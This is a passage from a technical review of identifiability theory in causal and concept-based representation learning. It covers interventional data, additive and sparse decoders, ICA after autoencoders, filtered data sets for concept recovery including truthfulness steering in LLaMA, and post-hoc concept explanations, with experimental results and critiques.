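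For more than two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know which pairs of data sets share a target, but not what that target is. They tested the two-variable theorem on 50 simulated processes by training a separate model for each choice of graph and targets. The correct choice usually gave the highest likelihood on held-out data, and only that choice gave an MCC close to 1.

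*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić et al., 2023) assumes that the learner knows the graph and all the intervention targets. One perfect intervention per variable is then enough when the mixing is smooth. But even with this knowledge, componentwise identification fails if any variable that has a parent is never intervened on. For instance, if the only interventions are on the disc's height, V₂ + cV₁ depends on V₁ in the same way in every environment, so c cannot be determined. Identification therefore also fails in this case when the graph is unknown.

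If the variables are independent, all but one of them need an intervention. Ten independent variables therefore need nine interventional data sets and one without interventions, compared with the 21 environments in the general theorem for auxiliary variables. Fewer are needed because each intervention changes only one variable. Each intervention must also change the slope of its target's log-density almost everywhere. If two variables have flat densities over the same rectangle in every environment, another model can mix the two variables inside that rectangle without changing any of the distributions.

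Real interventions often target several variables at once. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk et al., 2024) extends the score method to this case. The change in the score is the sum of the changes that the separate targets would cause. Suppose three environments target variables {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Adding the first two changes and subtracting the third gives twice the change for variable 1 alone. The target sets are unknown, so the algorithm tries combinations until it finds a change confined to a single direction, which only a target without parents can cause. For n variables, this works if there are n linearly independent target sets and each variable switches to the same new mechanism whenever it is a target.

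The table compares the main results. All except the general theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues also use data without interventions.

| Result | Mixing | Interventions | What the learner knows about targets | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One do intervention per variable | Nothing | Order, shift and scale |
| Varici and colleagues, single targets | Linear | One perfect per variable | Nothing | Order and scale |
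| Varici and colleagues, several targets | Linear | Perfect, with n independent target sets | Nothing | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Smooth | One perfect per variable | Nothing | Componentwise |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Smooth | Two perfect per variable | Which data sets share a target | Componentwise |
| Liang and colleagues | Smooth | One perfect per variable | All targets, and the graph | Componentwise, in a known order |
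| Liang and colleagues | Smooth | One soft per variable | All targets, and the graph | Each variable may contain its direct and indirect causes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | At least one soft per variable | Nothing | Graph recovered, but a variable may contain its causes |

Finite data make the graph harder to recover than the table suggests. In the multi-target simulations with perfect interventions, ten observed variables and 100,000 samples per environment, the MCC fell from 0.98 with four latent variables to 0.87 with eight, and the average number of wrong edges rose from 0.75 to 9.7. The random graphs had about 3 edges with four latent variables and about 14 with eight.

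### Soft interventions on genes

Biologists can activate chosen genes in a cell and then measure the activity of thousands of others. The measurement usually destroys the cell, so they cannot observe the same cell before and after activation. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their method for unpaired data. They model gene activation as a soft intervention that shifts a latent variable.

The experiment used 5,000 measurements from each of 8,907 untreated cells and 99,590 cells in which researchers had activated one or two of 105 genes. The model trained only on untreated cells and cells with one activated gene, then predicted the results of activating 112 pairs of genes. Its average R² was 0.98 over all 5,000 measurements and 0.88 over the 20 genes whose activity changed most, which is the harder test. For some pairs, the model predicted the wrong subpopulation of cells, possibly because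 the two genes interact.

As in the drug example, the theory guarantees correct predictions for new combinations even though the learned variables remain ambiguous. The analysis also produced a graph over seven groups of genes, which included two links that earlier research had found, from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the true graph, so the data cannot show how many of the other links are right.

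### A test with lights and polarisers

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, ran a test in which the true variables were known. They used a "light tunnel", a box with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five inputs control what the camera sees: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The pixel values are roughly proportional to the light settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to the squared cosine of the angle between them. A supervised network can recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contain enough information to determine them.

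Gamella and colleagues tested several methods, including contrastive CRL, which Simon Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023. Its theorem covers nonlinear mixing if the causal model is linear and Gaussian and there is one intervention per variable. Gamella and colleagues generated inputs to fit these assumptions and collected 10,000 images in each of six environments. They also tested CITRIS, which uses time series and takes the target of each intervention as input. They ran both methods on output from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel as well.

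| Method and measure | Real data | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: wrong edges in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² between each variable and its own coordinates (should be high) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: largest R² with another variable's coordinates (should be low) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Contrastive CRL worked fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where the graphs it learned also varied widely between training runs. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. Real light sources flicker and real sensors add noise, in ways that do not fit the usual model of noise added after mixing. But the simulator also replaces the optics with a small neural network, so differences other than noise may have contributed to the failure.

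CITRIS failed even without the noise, which suggests that training was at least part of the problem. The original CITRIS experiments used the true variables to choose among trained models, a step that Gamella and colleagues left out as unrealistic. A third method, which compares views from different sensors, recovered the light colours but not the filter angles. Although one of the sensors measures the angle almost directly, the method's image encoder did not learn to find the angle in the pictures.

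A computer program generated the causal relations among the experiment's five inputs, so only the mixing was real. The methods failed even though their assumptions about the causal model held. A method that passed this test could still fail where the causal relations are also real.

*CIDER-FM* (2026) also uses the light-tunnel data, but to predict how the red light affects a sensor reading when the filter angles are hidden. It does not try to recover the angles. *CausalVerse* (2025) returns to simulation, offering realistic images and videos with up to 129 latent variables, compared with the tunnel's five, but simulations cannot show how well a method works on data from real sensors.

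### Intervening on concepts nobody has named

Zhang and colleagues note, as an objection to their own assumptions, that anyone who can intervene on every latent variable already has partial knowledge of all of them. If the aim is to discover unknown concepts, requiring such interventions seems to assume much of the answer. They add that some interventions are impossible, such as changing the rainfall over a region, and that drugs often affect several variables at once.

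In the gene experiment, the researchers knew which genes they had activated but did not need to know how the genes group into latent variables. The model placed 105 genes into seven groups. The researchers did need interventions that together target every latent variable. If no intervention targets a variable that has a parent, that variable may stay mixed with its causes, however good the other interventions are. Under polynomial mixing, the data still determine the number of latent variables, so researchers can tell if they have fewer interventions than variables.

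Two papers from 2026 reduce the need to design interventions. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) recovers the graph, the intervention targets and a linear mixing from a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Each intervention may have several unknown targets, which don't have to be chosen carefully. The minimum of one intervention per variable applies when each intervention has a single target. The paper also gives finite-sample guarantees, which most of this theory lacks. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows general mixing and any combination of soft and perfect interventions, as long as the mechanisms change enough between environments. It recovers the graph, but a learned variable may still combine a true variable with some of that variable's parents.

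The objection is stronger for concepts such as sentiment. A perfect intervention on the sentiment of product reviews could mean asking writers to praise or criticise each product according to a coin toss. Anyone who can give that instruction already has the concept and could label the reviews instead. Editing a trained model's activations does not achieve the same thing, because it does not change the process that produced the text. The theorems are more useful in fields such as genetics, where researchers can perturb a system long before they know which variables describe it.

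## Restrictions on how latent variables produce the data

Labels, pairs and interventions all add information about the latent variables. If we restrict the mixing function instead, ordinary unlabelled data can be enough to identify them, because the restriction may exclude the entangled decoders that the impossibility theorem relies on. Requiring the mixing to be linear is too strong a restriction for images. Researchers have studied weaker ones, such as requiring the decoder to sum a separate contribution from each object, to have few connections between latent and observed variables, or to nearly preserve distances.

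### Images as sums of objects

Suppose a picture shows a red ball and a blue ball on a black background. We could draw each ball on its own black canvas and add the two canvases pixel by pixel. A decoder that works this way is called additive:

g(z) = g₁(z_A) + g₂(z_B) + …

Here z_A, z_B and so on are separate blocks of latent variables, one for each object. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that an additive decoder that rebuilds every training picture exactly must recover these blocks. The theorem assumes that:

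- The true and learned decoders are both additive with the same block sizes, and the total number of latent variables is known.
- Both decoders are smooth and invertible with smooth inverses, and the part for each object is injective.
- The latent values in the training data have a density and form a connected region.
- The true decoder is "sufficiently nonlinear", a condition explained below.

The order of the blocks and an invertible transformation inside each one remain undetermined. One learned block therefore holds the red ball's position and another holds the blue ball's, but each may use an unknown, even curved, coordinate system. Each part of the learned decoder renders one true object plus a constant image, and these constant images sum to zero.

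These conditions on the latent distribution are mild, since the latent variables may depend on or even cause one another, and the connected region may have almost any shape. If the region were in separate pieces, however, a learned block could represent the red ball in one piece and the blue ball in another.

Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer kinds of picture. For example, the brightness of the single disc from earlier sections multiplies the pixels that its position selects, so the picture is not a sum of a brightness part and a position part. Additivity could separate this disc from a second disc, but not the disc's brightness from its position.

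### Why additivity excludes mixing

Let each block contain one latent variable, and suppose a rival model uses variables rotated by 45 degrees, so that z₁ = (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2. Whether the rival decoder is still additive depends on how the pixels respond to the true variables:

| Pixel value | Same pixel in the rotated variables | Still additive? |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + 2z₂ | (3ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 | Yes |
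| z₁² + z₂² | ẑ₁² + ẑ₂² | Yes |
| z₁³ + z₂³ | (ẑ₁³ + 3ẑ₁ẑ₂²)/√2 | No |

The last pixel contains the cross term ẑ₁ẑ₂², which no sum of separate functions of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ can produce. One such pixel is enough to rule out this rotation, but the rotation remains possible if the picture has only pixels of the first two kinds.

The proof extends this to every smooth rival. A smooth decoder is additive exactly when the mixed second derivatives between blocks are zero for every pixel. Writing gᵢ for the contribution of zᵢ to a given pixel, the rival decoder must therefore satisfy

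Σᵢ [gᵢ′(zᵢ) · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ + gᵢ″(zᵢ) · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂)] = 0

The slopes gᵢ′ and curvatures gᵢ″ differ between pixels, but the terms that describe the rival variables are the same for every pixel. With two latent variables, each pixel gives one linear equation in the same four unknowns. If four pixels give linearly independent equations, all four unknowns must be zero. In particular, (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) = 0, so at any given point each true variable responds to only one learned variable. For the 45-degree rotation, these products are −½ and ½. Their contributions to each equation cancel when the two curvatures are equal, as with the squares, but not in general with the cubes.

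Sufficient nonlinearity means that enough of these equations are linearly independent at every latent value in the training data. Pixels have the same role here as environments do in the theorems on auxiliary variables, which use the slopes and curvatures of log-densities instead. For two balls that each move in two dimensions, the condition requires at least ten pixel values, and a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. Lachapelle and colleagues checked the condition numerically for simulated pictures of two balls. Their measure of independence, which runs from 0 to 1, never fell below about 0.97.

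That check requires the true decoder, so it works only in simulation. Additivity can be partly tested on real data. If a flexible additive decoder cannot rebuild the pictures, the assumption is probably wrong for the chosen blocks. A good fit shows that an additive description exists, but the variables that generated the pictures could still be an entangled version of the variables in that description.

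### Combinations missing from the training data

An additive decoder can also draw combinations that were missing from its training data. Suppose the training pictures include the red ball at every height and the blue ball at every height, but never both in the upper half. Each part of the learned decoder has been trained on the full range of its own ball, so the sum is correct for the missing combinations too. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation. Disentanglement alone does not guarantee it, because training does not constrain the output of an unrestricted decoder outside the training region.

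They compared additive and non-additive decoders on simulated pictures of two balls. For heights, the score is the MCC with rank correlations, which allow for curved but monotonic relationships. For two-dimensional positions, the score measures how well a regression tree predicts each true block from the learned block matched to it. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the best possible score is 100.

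| Data | Non-additive decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only, never both in the upper half | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| The missing combinations of heights | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Two-dimensional positions, sampled independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Two-dimensional positions, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the training images well, so the difference would not have shown up in reconstruction error. A few bad runs account for most of the additive decoder's shortfall. In the worst run on heights, the learned latent values formed a disconnected region, although the true values did not.

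The team also trained additive decoders on data that violated the connectedness assumption, with the second ball always near the top or near the bottom. The average score fell to 69.5. In a typical run, each learned coordinate still followed one ball, and the decoder could still generate images of new combinations. The score was low because rank correlation penalises a coordinate that does not consistently rise or consistently fall with its ball's height, and one coordinate did not.

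Not every new combination of latent values makes sense. If the training data include some images with ball A to the left of ball B and others with ball A to the right, the decoder can place both balls at the same point. The theorem guarantees only that the resulting image is the sum of the two object images.

### When objects hide one another

Additivity fails when one object blocks the view of another. Suppose a red ball stays still while a blue ball moves in front of it. The red ball's latent variables do not change, so its part of an additive decoder must keep producing the same image. But some red pixels have to disappear, and the blue ball's part cannot remove them for every position and colour of the red ball. Lachapelle and colleagues removed images with hidden objects from their two-dimensional data sets.

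Practical models for separating objects usually handle this with masks, which assign each pixel to an object. The mask for one object depends on all the others, so these decoders are not additive and the theorem does not cover them. It also does not cover scenes where the number of objects varies or where two objects look identical. Swapping identical objects leaves the picture unchanged, so the decoder is not injective. The theorem therefore only partly explains why models of this kind can separate objects without labels.

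### Sparse mixing

Mixing is sparse when each observed variable depends on only a few latent variables. The learner looks for a decoder that fits the data with as few of these dependencies as possible. Sparse mixing differs from sparse latent codes, where few latent variables are active for any one input.

In the earlier example of two fair coins, the rival description replaces the second coin, z₂, with ẑ₂ = z₁z₂, which records whether the coins agree. If one sensor depends only on coin one and another only on coin two, the true decoder has two connections. The rival decoder has three, because recovering coin two requires both ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Sparsity therefore favours the true description. If the second sensor depends on both coins, both decoders have three connections and sparsity does not distinguish them.

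Yujia Zheng and colleagues proposed a condition in 2022 that excludes such ties. Each latent variable must be the only shared cause of some set of observed variables. Intersecting the sets of causes of those observed variables then isolates the latent variable, just as intersections isolate factors in paired data. A lamp that affects every sensor violates the condition, because every intersection then includes the lamp and no other latent variable can be isolated.

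*Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines sparse mixing with changes across environments. It assumes that the latent variables have a smooth, positive density and are independent within each environment. A latent variable that does not affect an observed variable is then independent of it within each environment. These independences remove some unknowns from the equations that relate the true and learned variables, so solving for the rest requires fewer environments.

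The number of environments needed depends on the group of latent variables that affect one set of observed variables but not a second, separate set. If the group has m variables, 2m + 1 environments can identify each of them, provided their distributions change in sufficiently different ways. With ten latent variables and groups of at most three, seven environments are enough, compared with 21 in the general theorem for auxiliary variables. With fewer environments, the group may still be recoverable as a block.

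Changes across environments can in turn make up for missing sparsity. If every latent variable affects every observed variable, the result of Li and colleagues reduces to that general theorem, and the larger number of environments is still enough. But the result still assumes that the latent variables are independent within each environment, so it does not cover latent variables that cause one another.

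It is hard to tell from data whether the true mixing is sparse. Li and colleagues note that a flexible neural network may use redundant connections, so a dense learned decoder does not prove that the true one is dense. They add a sparsity constraint to a VAE and to a GAN to discourage such connections. A much worse fit under the constraint is evidence against sparsity, although poor training could also worsen the fit.

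Sparse mixing in this sense also suits some data better than others. A disc that can move anywhere on the screen can affect every pixel, so its connections are dense even though it covers only a few pixels at a time. In 2023, Jack Brady and colleagues proposed a local version for images, in which each pixel depends on only one object at any moment, but that object can change. Lachapelle and colleagues show that such decoders are a special case of additive decoders if they are smooth enough.

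### Decoders that nearly preserve distances

A third restriction concerns geometry. Nelson and colleagues consider decoders that do not stretch or shrink small distances by much:

‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖ for nearby z and z′

A function with this property is locally bi-Lipschitz. If L = 0, it preserves small distances exactly. If L = 0.1, it can stretch them by at most 10% or shrink them by at most about 9%.

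Their first theorem concerns statistical identifiability, the agreement between training runs. It applies to any network in which training determines the final output, and g may be the whole part of the network that comes after the representation. It assumes that g is smooth and injective and that the representations fill a convex region. Two optimally trained networks then have the same representation up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error of at most

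ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

Here Δ is the diameter of the representation space, and c_D depends only on its number of dimensions, D.

The proof passes a representation from the first network through the first decoder and then through the inverse of the second. Since both networks give the same output, this yields the second network's representation of the same input. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the combined map changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². A theorem from geometry shows that a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to one that preserves them exactly, and on a convex region every map that preserves distances exactly is rigid.

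The bound is loose. In three dimensions, c_D is about 18.8, so if the decoder preserves distances to within 1%, the bound permits an error of about 2.7 times the diameter of the whole space, which guarantees nothing. Limiting the error to a tenth of the diameter would require an L of about 0.000014. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting that agreement improves as L falls than for predicting how good the agreement will be.

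Nelson and colleagues tested this prediction with pairs of small autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied L by changing the networks' activation function. When L was lower, the two representations differed less after the best rigid alignment, even though the networks did not reconstruct the digits perfectly. They excluded 11 of the 60 runs for poor reconstruction.

### Removing the rotation with ICA

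Preserving distances cannot remove the rotation, because rotations preserve distances too. But only rigid transformations and a small error remain, so the problem is close to linear and linear ICA can remove the rotation, although it fails for arbitrary nonlinear mixing. The method trains an ordinary autoencoder, whitens its representation and applies ICA. Theorem 2 shows that, if ICA converges to a clear optimum, two runs agree up to order and sign, with an error that shrinks as ε does.

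Structural identifiability requires more assumptions. By Theorem 3, the method approximately recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if those factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the true mixing function also nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a white square on a black background. Moving the square slightly to the right adds a strip of white pixels on one side and removes a strip on the other. These strips are the same size wherever the square starts, so equal steps in position change the picture by equal amounts. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one. With a fourfold range of sizes, the same step changes the picture by up to twice as much in Euclidean distance. The theorem still applies, but its bound is again larger than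 the whole latent space.

Hidden objects violate this restriction too. If a ball moves while it is completely behind another, the picture does not change, so no value of L satisfies the lower bound.

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is hard to test. Researchers can estimate how much a trained decoder stretches distances at sampled points, but the theorem depends on the worst point. They cannot inspect the true mixing function. There is some reason to expect trained decoders to come close to meeting the condition, because common techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourage strong stretching. This is better evidence that separate training runs will agree with each other than that they will recover the true factors.

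### Disentanglement benchmarks

The team tested the method on four image data sets with known factors. The table shows modularity, which measures how much each learned coordinate carries information about only one factor. The third column gives the best result among β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE, an autoencoder with constraints inspired by biology. QLAE is an autoencoder with discrete latent values.

| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | Best of three specialised methods | QLAE |
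|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (a rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (a rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

ICA improved modularity greatly on three data sets but hardly at all on MPI3D, the only one with photographs. On average, the combination did better than each of the three specialised methods. Nelson and colleagues describe the results as state of the art, but QLAE, which they report only in the appendix, scored higher on every data set. The results with ICA also varied considerably between runs, with standard errors of 0.09 or more on every data set except Shapes3D.

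Training and ICA used no labels, but the team used the known factors to choose the strength of weight decay and when to stop training. The scores therefore show what the method can achieve with good settings, and someone with only unlabelled images might get lower scores.

### Cell microscopy

Biologists can alter a gene in cells, then stain and photograph them. The photographs also differ for technical reasons, such as the microscope used or the plate that held the cells. These differences, called batch effects, can hide the effect of the gene or be mistaken for it. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representations of OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on such images, to see whether it would separate biological variation from batch effects.

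They trained classifiers to tell altered cells from unaltered ones and tested them on plates not used for training. They measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured concentration, or how much better the most useful quarter of the coordinates predicts the alteration than the other three quarters do.

| Representation | AUROC, averaged over six genes | Concentration |
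|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.73 | 0.39 |

ICA gave the highest AUROC for all six genes, but the gain over whitening alone was small, between 0.004 and 0.025. Randomly rotating the whitened representation made it worse, so the choice of axes matters. The classifiers used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when the relevant information is in a few coordinates.

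Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA disentangles biological variation from batch effects, but their evidence is indirect. The classifier performed better on new plates, as we would expect if it relied less on batch effects, and the concentration scores show that information about the gene is in fewer coordinates. Neither measure shows which coordinates contain information about the plates. A more direct test would check whether the coordinates that best predict the genetic change predict the plate poorly.

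## Recovering selected concepts and matching them to human names

Most of the theorems so far are about recovering all the latent variables. For photographs or text, nobody knows how many latent variables there are, and the required number of environments or interventions usually grows with the number of variables. Someone who cares about five concepts may not need the rest. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues therefore ask what data are enough to recover only selected concepts (*Learning Interpretable Concepts*, 2024).

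### Concepts as directions, data sets as filters

In their framework, the simplest concept is an atom, a direction a in the latent space. Its value for an observation is ⟨a, z⟩, a weighted sum of the entries of z. If a represents brightness, all pictures with brightness b satisfy ⟨a, z⟩ = b, so they lie in a flat slice of the latent space. More generally, a concept is a matrix A with one row per atom, and the observations with value b form the affine subspace Az = b. For example, the matrix for "small dark red object" has two rows, one for size and one for redness.

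The theory requires only that the selected concepts are linear in some representation z, and that an injective, differentiable function maps z to the data. The entries of z need not be the variables that physically generated the data. Rajendran and colleagues assume linearity because researchers have found linear directions for concepts in many trained networks, including language models.

An environment is a filtered data set. Someone starts with a general collection of pictures and keeps those whose brightness looks close to b. People judge brightness imperfectly, so the filter includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². If p(z) is the distribution before filtering, the distribution afterwards is

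p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / (2σ²))

A filter on several atoms multiplies p(z) by one such factor per atom. The original distribution p(z) can have any density, so the concepts may depend on one another in any way. iVAE, by comparison, requires them to be independent within each environment. Filtered data are easier to obtain than interventional data. For instance, hospitals that admit patients by severity produce filtered data without anyone changing how ill the patients are.

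### Why n + 2 data sets are enough

Subtracting the log-density of the unfiltered data from that of a filtered data set removes both p(z) and the unknown Jacobian, as in the proof for iVAE. Let t₁ be the height of the disc and t₂ its brightness, with σ = 1. Three filters give the following differences, apart from constants:

| Filter | Log-density minus that of the unfiltered data |
|---|---|
| Height near 1 | −(t₁ − 1)²/2 |
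| Brightness near 1 | −(t₂ − 1)²/2 |
| Height near 0 and brightness near 0 | −t₁²/2 − t₂²/2 |

The first two rows show how far each concept is from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1. Adding these rows and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves t₁ + t₂. For almost every picture, only one choice of "above" or "below" for each concept gives the right sum. Four data sets, including the unfiltered one, are therefore enough to recover two concepts.

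The general theorem covers n atoms whose directions are linearly independent. Let M be a matrix with one row per filtered data set and one column per atom. Its entry is 1/σ² if the filter uses that atom and 0 otherwise. Let B be the same matrix with each nonzero entry multiplied by the value that the filter selects. There are two diversity conditions:

- M has rank n, and there is a vector v such that vᵀM = 0 but no entry of vᵀB is zero. In other words, some combination of the log-density differences cancels every square and keeps a linear term for every atom. In the example, v = (1, 1, −1).
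- For any two atoms i and j, some filter uses i but not j. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, the conference version of the paper, explain why: if all red objects are large and all large objects are red, nobody can tell "red" from "large".

The first condition requires at least n + 1 filtered data sets, or n + 2 including the unfiltered one. This number is enough if any n rows of M are linearly independent and the selected values come from a continuous distribution. Five concepts therefore need seven data sets, regardless of the dimension of the latent space. Adapting the proof for iVAE would require 2n + 1 data sets, or eleven for five concepts. The learner does not need to know which atoms each filter used.

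The reduction from 2n + 1 depends on filters that combine concepts. If every filter used a single atom, cancelling that atom's square would take a second filter on the same atom at a different value, and the total would again be 2n + 1. The filtering noise for a given atom must also have the same variance in every data set.

### The linear ambiguity

Nobody observes the latent space, so the data cannot determine its coordinates. Suppose z = (2, 1) and a = (1, 0), so the concept's value is a·z = 2. Another model could have latent variables z′ = (z₁ + z₂, z₂) = (3, 1) and produce the same data with a decoder that first undoes this change. With the direction a′ = (1, −1), the concept's value is still 3 − 1 = 2. The same construction works for any invertible linear map, so neither z nor the direction a is identifiable.

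The concept's value is identifiable up to scale and shift, because a model can measure brightness in different units and adjust the filters to match, and the order of the atoms is arbitrary. This guarantee is stronger than linear identifiability of the selected concepts, since a recovered value does not mix several of them. The rest of the latent space stays undetermined because no filter acts on it.

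### Tests on simulated data and trained models

To test the theorem, Rajendran and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish each filtered data set from the unfiltered one. Its last layer combined squares and linear terms, as in the formula for the log-densities. They looked for two to four concepts in latent spaces with three to eight dimensions. R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 and the MCC from 0.86 to 0.98. A high R² with a lower MCC suggests that the learned values still mixed the concepts somewhat, although the theorem predicts no mixing. These latent spaces were much smaller than the thousand-dimensional ones that motivate the theory.

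Rajendran and colleagues also examined two CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A caption works somewhat like a filter, since "a red flower" describes only some of all images. The team used labels to fit a direction for each factor of Shapes3D, the data set of coloured geometric objects. On new images, values along the object-shape direction clustered around a different level for each shape, and the two models' values were roughly linearly related. This supports the assumption that concepts are linear, but it does not test recovery from filtered data, because the labels determined the directions.

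The language-model experiment was meant to make a model answer more truthfully. It built on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a steering method that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. ITI records a model's activations on true and false answers to the same questions, averages the differences, and adds that average to the activations when the model answers a new question.

The affine framework suggests why averaging works. Suppose the activations h satisfy Ah = b₀ for false answers and Ah = b₁ for true ones. Subtracting a false answer's activations from a true one's gives the desired shift, b₁ − b₀, plus changes specific to that question. Averaging over varied questions preserves the shift and tends to cancel the rest. A weighted average also preserves the shift if the weights add up to 1, so Rajendran and colleagues gave more weight to training questions that resemble the current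 one. They did this with a "steering matrix", which computes a different steering vector for each question.

They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The last column shows how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
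|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| ITI, average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix improved on ITI by only 0.7 percentage points and disturbed the model more. Rajendran and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It does not test their theorem, because they assume that the language model has already learned a linear concept of truth, and they use answers people have labelled true or false.

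### Discovering concepts in a trained encoder

People who want to explain an existing network often have neither filtered data nor labels. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) describes an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to rely on darkness. Finding this error requires an explanation that separates "dark" from "jack-o'-lantern", although the two usually occur together.

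If the encoder's output is e = Dz, where z contains the true components and D is an unknown invertible matrix, the task is to find a matrix M such that Me equals z up to order and scale. PCA succeeds if the components are uncorrelated with unequal variances and D preserves lengths and angles. ICA works for any invertible D if the components are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

Both methods look for uncorrelated coordinates, so they fail when the components are correlated. If darkness and jack-o'-lanterns have a correlation of 0.8, the correct coordinates have that correlation too.

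Leemann and colleagues therefore use the way components affect pixels, and make no assumption about how the components are distributed. Their two criteria concern the effect of a very small change in each component:

- **Disjoint mechanisms.** Different components change different pixels. The pixels that a component affects may vary from picture to picture.
- **Independent mechanisms.** The components may change the same pixels, but their patterns of change are perpendicular when we treat them as vectors. This is the condition that Gresele and colleagues proposed for nonlinear ICA.

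The encoder must also be "faithful", meaning that it preserves all the components linearly and does not respond to any small change to the picture that the components could not cause. The gradient of each encoder output with respect to the pixels is then a weighted sum of the components' separate pixel patterns. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for an M such that no two of the new coordinates have nonzero gradients at the same pixel. If two coordinates contained the same component, both gradients would be nonzero at that component's pixels. Each component can therefore appear in only one coordinate, and because M is invertible, each coordinate contains exactly one component.

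Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) looks for perpendicular gradients instead, a weaker requirement that needs an extra condition. Let c₁ and c₂ be perpendicular patterns with squared lengths s₁ and s₂. The mixtures αc₁ + βc₂ and γc₁ + δc₂ are perpendicular whenever αγs₁ + βδs₂ = 0. Mixtures can satisfy this equation for one picture, but the same mixtures cannot satisfy it for two pictures with different ratios s₁/s₂. The theorem therefore requires two pictures between which this ratio differs for every pair of components.

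In images of a slightly blurred disc on a black background, only some ratios vary. DMA does not apply because moving the disc and brightening it affect some of the same pixels. The changes are perpendicular, however, because a small movement raises the pixel values on one side of the disc and lowers them equally on the other. Moving a brighter disc changes the pixels more, while the effect of adding a fixed amount of brightness stays the same, so IMA can separate brightness from position. Horizontal and vertical movements always have effects of equal size, so IMA cannot distinguish these two axes from a pair of diagonal ones.

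### From synthetic shapes to birds

Each of two simple synthetic data sets satisfied the conditions of only one method, and only that method recovered the components perfectly. Leemann and colleagues then trained encoders on Shapes3D with correlated factors. The table gives DCI scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Encoder and correlated factors | Original coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
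|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE; floor and background colour | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE; orientation and size | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Classifier; none | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Classifier; floor and background colour | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

DMA was best in 11 of the 12 combinations of four VAEs and three correlated pairs. The second row shows the exception. ICA was much better for the classifier when the factors were uncorrelated, as its theorem would suggest.

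The advantage was less clear on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robotic arm. DMA scored below the encoder's original coordinates on the mutual information gap in all 12 combinations, but above them on another metric in seven. The methods' assumptions may fit rendered shapes better than photographs.

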